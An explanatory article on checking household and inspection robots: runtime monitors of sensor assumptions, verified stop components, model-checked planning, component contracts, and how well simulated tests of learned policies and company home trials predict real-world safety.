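The Brahms proofs about the Care-O-bot assumed that only one person was in the house. To monitor this assumption, a programmer has to restate it in terms of sensor readings, since household sensors usually detect a pressed seat or an open door, not the number of people. One candidate is "two sofa seats are never occupied at the same time", or G ¬(seat1 ∧ seat2). This relies on one person never triggering both seat sensors, but she would if she put a heavy bag down beside her.

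A monitor can return three verdicts. "Violated" means that the readings so far break the formula, whatever happens later. "Satisfied" means that nothing later can break it. "Not yet known" means that both outcomes are still possible. A formula such as "a visitor never sits down", with no end date, can't reach "satisfied", because a visitor might sit down tomorrow. If the formula covers only noon to 9 p.m., the monitor can give a final verdict at 9.

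On an invented day, the monitor might produce these verdicts:

| Time | What happens | Seats occupied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | The resident sits on the sofa | One | Not yet known |
| 2:00 | Her daughter arrives and goes to the kitchen | One | Not yet known |
| 2:25 | The daughter sits down beside her | Two | Violated |
| 5:00 | The daughter leaves | One | Violated |

The assumption was false from 2:00, so the verdict came 25 minutes late. If the daughter had stayed in the kitchen, the monitor would have reported "satisfied" at 9 p.m. because the condition it checks on the seats would have held, even though the assumption about the people was false. The robot also needs a separate rule to decide when the visit is over, because a verdict about the whole day stays "violated" after the daughter leaves.

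A monitor's verdict always stays "not yet known" for a liveness property without a deadline, such as the requirement that the Care-O-bot eventually go to the kitchen after each instruction. The robot may still arrive, and even if it does, it may ignore a later instruction. If the property sets a two-minute deadline, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the robot misses it.

After a violation, the robot can ask the resident whether someone is with her, alert a carer, or switch to rules verified for two people. It can also suspend only the functions that depend on the assumption. If it can't tell who opened the tablet box, it shouldn't record the resident's dose as taken. It could still warn about the fridge, because the proofs that let sensor values change freely hold for any number of people.

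### A small program that can stop the robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, add a separately verified safety component to a robot whose main software is unverified. The robot is a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled commercial machine, and its task is to inspect a nuclear waste store. Standard navigation software estimates its position from laser scans and plans its path, but noise or position errors can lead to unsafe movements. The safety component enforces a single requirement, that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

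The component is an agent with a single plan. If the smallest distance in the laser scan falls below 5 cm, the agent receives the belief "too close". It then sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped". A program between the navigation software and the wheels normally passes on every speed command, but after a stop signal it sends a speed of zero instead.

Benjumea and colleagues verified the agent and the intermediary separately. For the agent they used AJPF, a model checker that explores every execution of the agent's own program, so nobody has to translate it into another language. The property was G(B too_close ⇒ F B stopped), where B means "the agent believes". The intermediary is written in Python, so they modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny proved three things about this model:

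- At the start, no stop request is active.
- When a message arrives from the agent, the stop request takes the value in the message, true or false.
- If a stop request is active when a speed command arrives, the output is zero. Otherwise the output is the same as the command.

The model checker AJPF can't express deadlines, so the researchers used "eventually" instead of "immediately" in the property, which they acknowledge is an approximation. At half a metre per second, the robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. If it stopped a full second later, it would still satisfy the property, even though it would already have hit the obstacle.

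The proof also covers only the agent's belief that the robot has stopped, not whether the wheels have, because the agent adds "stopped" as soon as it has sent the signal. The part of the verification environment printed in the paper can make "stopped" true at random, but it never makes "too close" true. If the complete environment never makes "too close" true either, the property passes automatically, and the proof would show nothing even about the agent's beliefs.

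A similar doubt applies to restarting. In the Dafny model, a stop request ends only when a "false" message arrives, but the printed agent code sends only "true". Benjumea and colleagues write that normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive. Either some other code sends "false", or the Python program behaves differently from its model. The proof therefore doesn't establish when the robot will start moving again, which is a safety concern if it stopped because of a person's foot.

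The researchers tested the complete system on a mission with three inspection points. In simulation, the safety component stopped the robot so often that they adjusted the navigation settings to keep paths out of unsafe areas. The component still intervened several times after that change. In a laboratory at the University of Manchester, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped in every case, but the paper doesn't give the number of cases, so the 3/n rule can't be used to bound the failure rate.

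The navigation software and the safety component also shared a laser scanner and a computer. If the scanner doesn't detect a glass table, the navigation software may steer towards it and the safety component won't intervene. Benjumea and colleagues plan to give the final version separate processors and sensors. They consider the design best suited to bounded, structured environments with well-defined hazards. A living room fits that description less well than a waste store does.

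### Checking a plan against the latest scan

A robot can also replace an assumption with a measurement. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) put a model checker on a small wheeled robot. The robot assumes nothing in advance about where the obstacles are. Whenever an obstacle blocks its path, the robot builds a new model from the current laser scan, uses the model checker to find a way round, and discards the model.

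In an earlier project with a simulated car, the model checker SPIN finished its search in about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging messages took about three seconds. Chandler and colleagues therefore built a stripped-down model checker into the robot's code. It runs on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer.

The robot drives straight ahead until the scan shows something in its path. It then makes a plan:

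1. It shifts the scanned points to where they will be, relative to the robot, when it reaches the place where it has to turn.
2. It looks for points in a rectangle on each side. If one of the rectangles is empty, it plans to turn 90 degrees that way and drive on.
3. If there is an obstacle close by on both sides, it plans to turn twice and go back the way it came.
4. Otherwise, it considers turning, driving as far as the obstacle on that side and turning again, and checks whether the way would then be clear.

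The model used in these steps has 15 states, each a possible future position. The scan determines which states are labelled "safe" and which are labelled "horizon", meaning that no known obstacle lies ahead. The checker then tests the formula ¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon)), where p U q means that p holds until q does. The formula is true if no safe route leads to open space. A counterexample is therefore a safe route to open space, and the robot follows it.

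Planning took between 2.5 and 21.6 milliseconds, within the researchers' limit of 100 milliseconds. The scanner is slower. It produces about five scans a second, so up to 200 milliseconds can pass before an obstacle appears in the data. A robot moving at 30 cm per second would travel 6 cm in that time.

The baseline controller reacts to one obstacle at a time. In a laboratory dead end, it collided in three of 45 runs, while the model-checking robot collided in none of its 45. This is weak evidence that model checking is safer, because two methods with the same collision rate would produce such a split about 12% of the time. By the 3/n rule, the true collision rate with model checking could still be nearly 7%.

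The evidence about routes is stronger. When each model-checking run is compared with each baseline run, the model-checking route is shorter in about 88% of the pairs. The robot also drove in a larger enclosure for five minutes at a time, twice with each method. With the baseline, it collided six times and went back into the dead end in both runs, spending 89 seconds there in one and 79 in the other. With model checking, it had no collisions and turned away each time it approached the dead end again.

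The method assumes that nothing in the surroundings moves, that the robot's movements are accurate enough and that scanner noise stays within limits. A scan can't confirm that nothing will move, because it shows only where things are at the time. If a resident steps up beside the robot after the scan, the model doesn't include her. During a turn, the robot tests for success using only the angle it has turned through.

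Chandler and colleagues also give an informal proof that no obstacle can enter the circle the robot needs for turning. The robot watches a strip of floor ahead, which must be as wide as the circle and extend beyond it by at least the distance the robot travels between checks. Anything beyond the strip at one check is then still outside the circle at the next. In the trials the strip was narrower than the circle, because a full-width strip would have kept the robot out of narrow passages. The robot's tail could therefore have hit something during a turn. It never did, but the proof doesn't apply to the settings used in the trials. A home robot that has to fit through doorways would face the same choice between a strip wide enough for the proof and one narrow enough to let it through.

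### Contracts between components

When a monitor reports a violation, someone has to find out which part of the software or the house caused it. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) write a contract for each component in the form A(input) ⇒ F G(output). This means that if the component's input satisfies the assumption A, its output will eventually satisfy the guarantee G. If one component's guarantee implies the next component's assumption, the two contracts can be chained, so satisfying the first component's assumption eventually leads to the second component's guarantee.

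Their main example is a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store. In simplified form, its four contracts are:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Nothing | It outputs exactly one estimated position |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | It reports arrival if and only if the estimated position is the one the rover was told to go to |
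| Radiation sensor | The reading is not negative | On command, it marks a point as inspected and rates it green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 or more) |
| Decision-making agent | The rating is green, orange or red | It inspects each new point, moves on if the rating is green, and otherwise returns to the exit |

A tool called Vanda translates the guarantees into monitors that read the messages between components. For one of the agent's guarantees, the monitor checks in every message that if the rover is at point i and hasn't yet inspected it, the current command is to inspect it. Because each message is checked on its own, the monitor can report a violation immediately, which it couldn't do for a guarantee that something will "eventually" happen.

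Vanda doesn't generate monitors for assumptions. Most assumptions concern the output of another component, whose guarantee already has a monitor, so a second check would be redundant. This reasoning doesn't cover assumptions about the surroundings, such as "only one person is in the house", because no component guarantees them. Luckcuck and colleagues recognise the problem and leave monitors for such assumptions to future work.

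In a hypothetical home robot, one component finds the resident. It assumes that only one person is in the house and guarantees to output exactly one room. Another component assumes that it receives one room and guarantees to give the medicine reminder there. A neighbour is in the kitchen while the resident sleeps upstairs. The first component outputs "kitchen", and the robot reminds the neighbour to take the tablets. Both guarantees hold, so neither component's monitor reports anything.

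The rover has a similar weakness, since any single position, even a wrong one, satisfies its localisation guarantee. To test navigation, the researchers compared the rover's true position in the simulator with its goal in 47 runs. It stopped 21.4 cm away on average, and they concluded that the component met its contract because this was within their 25 cm tolerance. In the worst run, however, it stopped 43 cm away. A guarantee has to hold in every run, so the worst run violated the contract if the tolerance is part of it. A monitor with access to the true position would have reported the violation, but a physical rover would need an independent way to measure its position.

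Luckcuck and colleagues also examined 56 earlier papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged that their approach would suit 20 of them. They classed ten as borderline, nine of which involved fixed groups of independent systems, including systems that communicate within a smart home.

### Missed violations, false alarms and delays

The usefulness of a monitor depends on how many violations it misses, how often it raises a false alarm and how quickly it responds. The three papers contain only part of this information:

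| Work | Where tested | Result | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjumea and colleagues | Simulation and laboratory | Stopped in every laboratory case, number not given | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chandler and colleagues | Laboratory, two robots | No collisions in 45 dead-end runs | One run in nine on the second robot | Up to 21.6 ms to plan |
| Luckcuck and colleagues | Simulation | No detection rate | Not reported | Negligible slowdown over 30 runs |

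The false alarm in the table happened when Chandler and colleagues moved their software to a second robot with a different scanner. In one of nine runs, the robot avoided something that wasn't there. The scan contained "ghost" points, perhaps from dust or a fault in the scanner's software. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly half.

They suggest ignoring points that don't appear in two consecutive scans. If one scan in 100 contained a ghost point, a robot with ten scans a second would react to one about every 10 seconds. With the two-scan rule, it would react only about every 17 minutes, provided ghост points appeared independently. The rule wouldn't help with a speck of dust that stays on the scanner, just as BERT 2's repeated readings didn't help when volunteers kept pulling too gently.

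Waiting for a second scan also delays the response to real obstacles. Chandler and colleagues say the extra delay is at most 10 milliseconds, but a scanner that produces ten scans a second has 100 milliseconds between scans.

If a monitor checks once a minute all day and one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, the resident gets about 1.4 false alarms a day and may stop paying attention to them. Requiring the second sofa seat to stay occupied for ten minutes before raising an alarm would prevent alarms from bags that she soon moves, but the robot would also detect visitors ten minutes later.

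The computation itself seems to cause little delay. The rover's monitors only reported violations, whereas software that holds back each message until it has checked it causes more delay. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a tool of this kind, RoboSC, which lengthened the robot's average control cycle by about 957%, or 33.5 microseconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels less than a fiftieth of a millimetre in that time. In a house, a sensor will usually take far longer to register the event.

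To measure a monitor's detection rate, testers need a separate record of the violations. For the one-person assumption, the household could keep a diary of visits. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 60 visits without a miss to show that the monitor misses fewer than 5%. With two visits a week, that would take 30 weeks in one home.

### When stopping is not safe

Benjumea and colleagues point out that a stopped robot may still be unsafe, for instance if it stops near a hazard. They call for a fuller safety argument that defines safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. In a home, a robot that stops in a doorway could block the way out during a fire.

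The safe response to a monitor's warning depends on the stage of the task, so somebody has to define and verify a response for each stage. Suppose a monitor detects that a second person has walked into the path of a robot helping a resident up from a chair. If the lift has not begun, the robot can stop. Partway through the lift, stopping would leave the resident half-standing, and letting go could make her fall. Lowering her back into the chair is probably best, but only if the chair is still behind her. Once she is upright, the robot may have to keep supporting her and call for help.

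The response must also finish in time. If a collision would happen 1.5 seconds after the second person steps in, and lowering the resident takes 1.2 seconds, that leaves 0.3 seconds in total for the sensors, monitor and controller to react. A monitor that waits half a second to rule out a false alarm would be too slow, even if it were perfectly accurate.

A model checker could verify the robot's response during the lift with a property such as G(violated ⇒ (supported U seated)), which means that after a violation the robot supports the resident until she is sitting down. This property holds in a model where the chair never moves. If the model lets someone move the chair, the property can fail, because the robot may have nowhere to put her down. The robot can check for the chair before the lift, but it also needs a safe response if the person who walks in pulls the chair away halfway through.

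## Learned robot policies: tests in simulation and behaviour in real rooms

Every proof about the Care-O-bot started from rules that a person could read. Many newer robots have no such rules, and their behaviour comes from a policy in the form of a trained neural network. In a vision-language-action model, the network receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and its output controls the robot's movements. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenVLA, whose seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) take up roughly 14 GB. None of these parameters is a readable rule, such as one that gives the doorbell priority over the fridge, so a verifier has nothing to translate for a model checker.

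A verifier can treat the policy's neural network as a mathematical function and calculate which outputs it can produce for a range of inputs. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods struggle with the scale and complexity of learned controllers. If the robot uses a camera, the verifier would also have to define the set of images the camera could capture in a kitchen. Developers therefore usually run the policy many times, mostly in simulation, and judge the recordings.

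### Turning a requirement into a score

ROVER divides the work between a regulator, who writes the requirements and sees only recorded runs, and a designer, who trains the policy. Sakano and colleagues tried the method on two policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. One drives a car in the video game *Mario Kart*, and the other steers a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to a target among obstacles.

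The requirements are formulas in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the operators G and F. One rule requires the TurtleBot to move away within 50 time steps whenever it comes within half a metre of an obstacle. If d is the distance to the obstacle, the formula is

G(d < 0.5 ⇒ F[0,50] d ≥ 0.5)

Each run gets a number, called its robustness, as well as a pass or fail. The condition d ≥ 0.5 has the value d − 0.5. F takes the highest value within its time window, and G takes the lowest value over the whole run. If the robot stays within 30 cm of a table leg for 50 steps, the run scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 or lower, and a negative score means a violation. If the robot always gets back to at least 60 cm from the leg in time, the run scores 0.1 or higher.

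For each rule, the regulator calculates the average score over all runs, the worst score, and the average score of the failing runs. The article defines the first measure as a sum, but the published figures are averages. For the rule about staying on the track, 92 runs at −19 and 8 runs at 1 give the published −17.4. If violations are frequent or severe, the regulator recommends improving the policy. If the worst score is far below the average failing score, the regulator recommends searching for rare, severe cases.

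The regulator also combines the results into a safety score, weighting each rule by its importance. The weights must also make the scores comparable, because a speeding score is in kilometres per hour and an obstacle score is in metres. Sakano and colleagues warn that scores for different formulas are not on a common scale.

The designer then changes the reward and trains the policy further. For the car, the designer increased the penalty for spending a long time off the track, added a penalty for speeding and removed the reward for a fast lap. For the TurtleBot, the changes were a small penalty for jerky turning and a larger one for being close to obstacles.

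### Results before and after retraining

| Rule | Runs that passed, before | After | Average failing score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% | −11.45 | −5.25 |
| Car: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Car: do not accelerate during a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | −1.56 | −2.13 |
| TurtleBot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
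| TurtleBot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| TurtleBot: do not linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% | −0.14 | −0.13 |

After retraining, all six pass rates rose, by an average of 39.5 percentage points. The published average is 43.8 because it counts the gain on sharp turns as 53 points, the figure in a table caption, although that pass rate rose only 27 points, from 9% to 36%. The retrained TurtleBot still broke the sharp-turn rule in nearly two-thirds of runs.

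The robustness scores add limited information. Every run that failed the track rule scored −19 because "on the track" is a label, not a distance, so the score does not distinguish a brief excursion from a long one. Fewer runs failed the acceleration rule after retraining, but their average score got worse, probably because retraining had removed mainly the mild failures. All the scores for sharp turns were close to zero, which require no action under one of ROVER's decision rules. The regulator still recommended an improvement, presumably because only 9% of runs had passed.

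It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the regulator's feedback. Sakano and colleagues describe the TurtleBot's first policy, trained for 500 episodes, as under-trained, and the second was trained for a few hundred more. They do not report results for a policy given the same extra training under the old reward. The share of runs that reached the goal in time tripled although neither change to the reward concerned time, which suggests that the extra training accounts for some of the improvement. The feedback may also have concerned the wrong rule, because the 18% pass rate is for lingering near obstacles in the article's text but for the time limit in its table.

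As with the Care-O-bot's medicine property, the formulas allow more than their descriptions suggest. A TurtleBot can satisfy the rule against long, sharp turns while turning sharply 89% of the time, if it repeatedly turns sharply for 50 steps and then gently for six. As printed, the acceleration formula covers turns in only one direction, because it tests whether the turning rate is above 1 and a turn the other way has a negative rate.

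The regulator's 100 runs of the car were all on one track, with the same goal and nothing else moving. They differed only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random, so a pass rate of 99% applies only to that track. ROVER tests recorded runs against precise requirements. It proves nothing about other runs, and Sakano and colleagues say they do not address coverage or rare events.

### A smaller room and a slower robot

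Sakano and colleagues then ran both TurtleBot policies on a physical robot. The real room measured 2.5 by 2.5 metres, a quarter of the area of the 5 by 5 metre simulated room, and the researchers halved the robot's speed. Both policies reached the goal, and the retrained one took a smoother path. The robot turned more often than it had in simulation.

Halving both the distances and the speed keeps the time needed to cross the room the same. However, the robot did not shrink, and the half-metre in the obstacle rule is a fifth of the real room's width but only a tenth of the simulated room's. The policy also bases its decisions on the distances to the goal and to surrounding objects, and many of these distances would be shorter in the smaller room than in training. The extra turns might come from these changes, from noise in the laser scanner or from delays in the wheels, and the trial cannot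 separate the causes. If the extra turns also appeared in a simulation with the small room and the lower speed, the hardware would probably not be the main cause.

The article presents the results of the physical trial as drawings of the robot's paths, without pass rates or the number of runs. Its abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation from "real-world validation", but that figure is the simulated gain from 9% to 36%. The trial shows that the network works on a physical robot and that the retrained policy took a smoother path in the runs shown, but not how often either policy would break a rule. If the true pass rates were 9% and 36%, about 40 physical runs of each policy would probably have revealed the difference.

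Researchers often slow a robot down for physical tests. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), a policy trained in simulation opened doors in three real environments, but the researchers ran it more slowly than in simulation for safety. Low speed also makes the test easier, because delays and errors in the model of the robot's movement matter less. Success at low speed is therefore weak evidence that the same policy would work at full speed.

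### Where simulated and real rooms differ

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, a difference between two environments, from the performance gap, a difference between two results. If J is the average reward that a policy π collects, the performance gap is

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The gap between results in simulation and in real trials can be small even when the environments differ a great deal. The first handover simulator's total was close to that of the real trials, although its failures had different causes. The gap can also be small for one policy and large for another in the same simulator.

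Some differences are in dynamics, or how things move and respond to force. Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and simplify contact, which matters for a robot that folds towels or grips a wet glass. They rarely model the battery, although a falling voltage reduces the force the motors can produce. Simulated people usually follow set movements and react in basic ways, and a policy may learn to rely on reactions that real people don't have.

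Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. Simulators often add the same simple random noise to every reading, whereas a real depth camera makes larger errors at some distances and leaves gaps at the edges of objects. A real laser beam reflects differently depending on the material and the angle. A policy trained to ignore simulated noise can still fail when a real sensor repeatedly misreads the same shiny surface.

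Actuation, the step from command to movement, adds delays and dead zones, in which small commands have no effect. Built-in motor software may also filter commands in ways the manufacturer doesn't disclose. The policy's computing time adds further delay. According to Grover and colleagues, a type of policy that refines each movement in many steps often updates only once or twice a second on a robot's onboard computer. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 25 to 50 cm between updates. A simulator that pauses while the network calculates would not show this delay.

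Simulated and real tests also differ in the scene and the design of the system. Simulated rooms tend to have clean layouts and simplified objects. A simulator can return every object to its exact position before a run, but nobody does this in a house. Real robots may lose messages or stop at a virtual wall that the simulator doesn't include.

Reinforcement learning can make these errors worse, because it reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward. If a simulated gripper can hold a cup in a physically impossible way, the policy may learn to depend on that grip. More runs in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the grip works there.

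### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Aljalbout and colleagues describe several measures of how closely a simulation matches reality. One is offline replay error. Researchers record a physical robot's commands and positions, send the same commands to the simulated robot and calculate the average squared distance between the two sets of positions. This can reveal wrong values for weight or friction in the simulation, but it does not test the simulated cameras, because the replayed commands don't depend on what the cameras record.

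To calculate the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, researchers test several policies in simulation and in real rooms, then take the Pearson correlation r between the simulated and real success rates. A value near 1 means that policies with higher simulated scores also do better in reality, but the two rates can still differ widely. r would be 1 even if every policy scored exactly 40 percentage points lower in simulation.

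*SimFoundry* (2026) contains paired results for two household tasks, stacking dishes and storing a marker pen:

| Policy | Dishes, real | Dishes, simulated | Marker, real | Marker, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 48% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 60% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.883 for the dishes and 0.915 for the marker, and the simulator never ranked two policies in the wrong order. A developer could reasonably use it to choose which policy to try first. But requiring 80% in simulation would have ruled out two policies that stacked the dishes in every physical trial. Three policies are also a small sample for judging a simulator, because random scores would put them in the right order one time in six.

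A fixed correction would not solve the problem, because the error differs between policies. For the dishes, the real success rate is higher than the simulated one by 66 points for π0, 36 for π0.5 and 40 for GR00T N1.6. The correction by Badithela and colleagues, which adds the average difference between paired trials, would therefore need pairs for the particular policy under test. The direction of the error also varies. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation. Overestimating success is more dangerous for a household, because the robot then performs worse at home than it did in simulation.

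Paired trials are scarce because someone has to rebuild the simulated scene physically, or the real scene in simulation, and then run the robot. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulated and real results for one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and explains that accurate physical copies of all its scenes would be very difficult to make. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends that every report state whether paired real trials exist, and how many.

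### A sound plan and a failed skill

In many robots that use language models, a planner turns a request such as "bring the red book to the sofa" into steps, and learned skills carry out each step. The steps again give software something it can read and check. Quartey's doctoral dissertation, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), separates three questions: whether the robot understood the request, whether its actions had their intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality.

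Quartey's system LIMP translates an instruction into a map of the relevant objects and explicit constraints on the task. A person can inspect both before the robot moves. The constraints can cover the route as well as the result. For example, they can require the robot to reach the sofa without entering a certain area.

To check a plan, software needs a description of each skill. "Pick up the book" might require a free gripper and a book within reach, and leave the robot holding the book. If each step's effects supply what the next step requires, the plan reaches its goal in the model. It reaches the goal in the house only if the skills have those effects there, an assumption built into the Care-O-bot models for driving and speaking. With a learned skill, the developer often has only test results to support that assumption.

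In *PAIR* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks involving smart appliances, idealised execution of the reference plans completed all 40 episodes of a diagnostic set, so those plans were sound. Six variants of vision-language-action models completed none of the 120 evaluation episodes. Of these episodes, 117 required placing an object, which the models did successfully 1.2% of the time. Most failures occurred because the robot had already failed to pick up the object or open the appliance's door. The models also struggled to press the small buttons on control panels.

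The requests in PAIR came from survey respondents and needed 9.9 steps on average. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the whole task succeeds only 35% of the time. To reach 90%, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time, even if the order of the steps has been checked.

A skill can also fail at its last step. In *VioLA* (2026), a humanoid robot took a bottle from a person, walked to a table and opened its hand while the bottle was tilted, so the bottle fell off the table. The task failed in all five trials. A typical plan assumes that after "release", the bottle is on the table. The robot did every step in the right order, but that assumption was wrong. A supervising component like the one in Safe-ROS could stop the robot near an obstacle, but it would not check the bottle's angle unless somebody had written a rule for it.

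Checking after each step can help. Quartey's PACTS trains a skill to predict its effects along with its movements, so that the robot can track its progress and replan if something goes wrong. But the prediction also comes from a trained network, so a camera view that causes a wrong movement may also cause a wrong prediction. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes an agentic system that intervenes while learned skills are running. It completed 13 of 20 trials on two physical tasks, compared with 5 of 20 for a simpler agentic system. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40, but the intervening system's true success rate could still be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

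Having a second network take over when the first fails is less promising. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a set of simulated tests, no policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and policies with different designs tended to fail in the same ways. Success on tests of physical reasoning fell to zero when the object was inside a container. If a home robot could not find a mug in a cupboard, a backup network with the same weakness would be of little help.

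### Success rates in unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026, the American company Figure published results from trials in 30 real homes where its robots had not been trained. Robots running its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, all of which the robots had practised elsewhere. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained in the same way, but without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%.

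This result is more relevant to a new customer than one from a laboratory kitchen, because the customer's home will also be unfamiliar to the robot. The comparison with 9% is evidence that the extra data helped. However, both numbers come from Figure, the robot's maker, and the news report omits the number of trials and how the company chose the homes. If Figure chose tidy homes with wide doorways, the rate in other homes could be much lower.

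As with BERT 2's ten volunteers, many trials in one home also add less information than the same number spread over different homes. If each home counts as one observation, the 95% interval around 56% is roughly 38% to 74%. The average is also of limited use to a particular household, because a 56% rate could mean that the robot succeeds about half the time in every home, or that it nearly always succeeds in 17 homes and nearly always fails in 13.

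A robot's reported success rate depends as much on the definition of success as on the choice of home. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) reports three rates for the same 20 runs of its best policy. The robot removed all the dirt in 60% of runs. The rate was 70% if barely visible spots were allowed, and 90% if a person could reposition the robot once when it got stuck. The 90% rate is relevant to a household only when someone is home to help.

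One of the other policies rarely got stuck but had a success rate of zero. It completed its movements and left the toilet dirty. A system that calls for help only when the robot stops moving would have missed those failures.

*Habilis-β* (2026) counts help more strictly. The robot repeats a task continuously, typically for an hour. The researchers record an intervention whenever an attempt exceeds a time limit or, in physical tests, whenever the operator ends the attempt and the robot needs outside help to recover. An hour is a short test for a household robot. By the 3/n rule, applied to hours instead of trials, one hour without an intervention is still consistent with a rate of up to three an hour. Showing that the robot needs help less than once in an eight-hour day would take 24 hours of operation without an intervention.

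None of these rates measures safety directly. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns of a mismatch between success on benchmarks and safety in a household, where an action can look plausible and still do harm. A robot that makes the bed passes the trial even if it knocks a glass off the bedside table, while one that correctly stops because a child is in the way fails. Testers could use ROVER's method to score the same recordings against safety rules. A bed-making run might then pass on completion but fail on a formula that limits the force on a person. That would need a record of the forces and of where people were, which video alone may not provide.

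### Remote operators and robots on sale

In 2026 the American company 1X was selling NEO, a humanoid home robot. Market Business News gives a price of $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, with US deliveries due to start that year. 1X (2026) said when it announced a new factory that it had sold its entire first year's production of more than 10,000 robots in five days. Robots from the factory were going to the company's research laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing" before any went to customers.

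In the same announcement, the company's head of manufacturing claims that 1X is building the "world's safest, most reliable humanoid robots". To support that comparison, 1X would need injury or failure rates for its own and competing robots, from similar homes and tasks. An internal testing programme is not enough by itself. Its results would have to include how many homes took part, what the robots did there and how often a person stepped in.

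Remote operators make those results harder to interpret. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes a robot that could do only very basic tasks alone, such as opening a door. For other chores, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in California controls the robot, seeing and hearing through it. Market Business News describes this service as remote expert supervision for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) notes that some of the most impressive humanoid robot demonstrations also involve remote control, so a video of a robot doing chores does not by itself show what its policy can do.

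A remote operator may well make the robot safer, because a person can recognise that a bottle is tilted or that a resident looks unwell even if nobody included those events in a model. But success under remote control depends on the robot, the operator and the internet connection together. It does not show what the policy would do alone if the connection failed while the robot was carrying a pan of hot water. Testers could find out by cutting the connection at different points in a task, with cold water in the pan, and recording what the robot does next.
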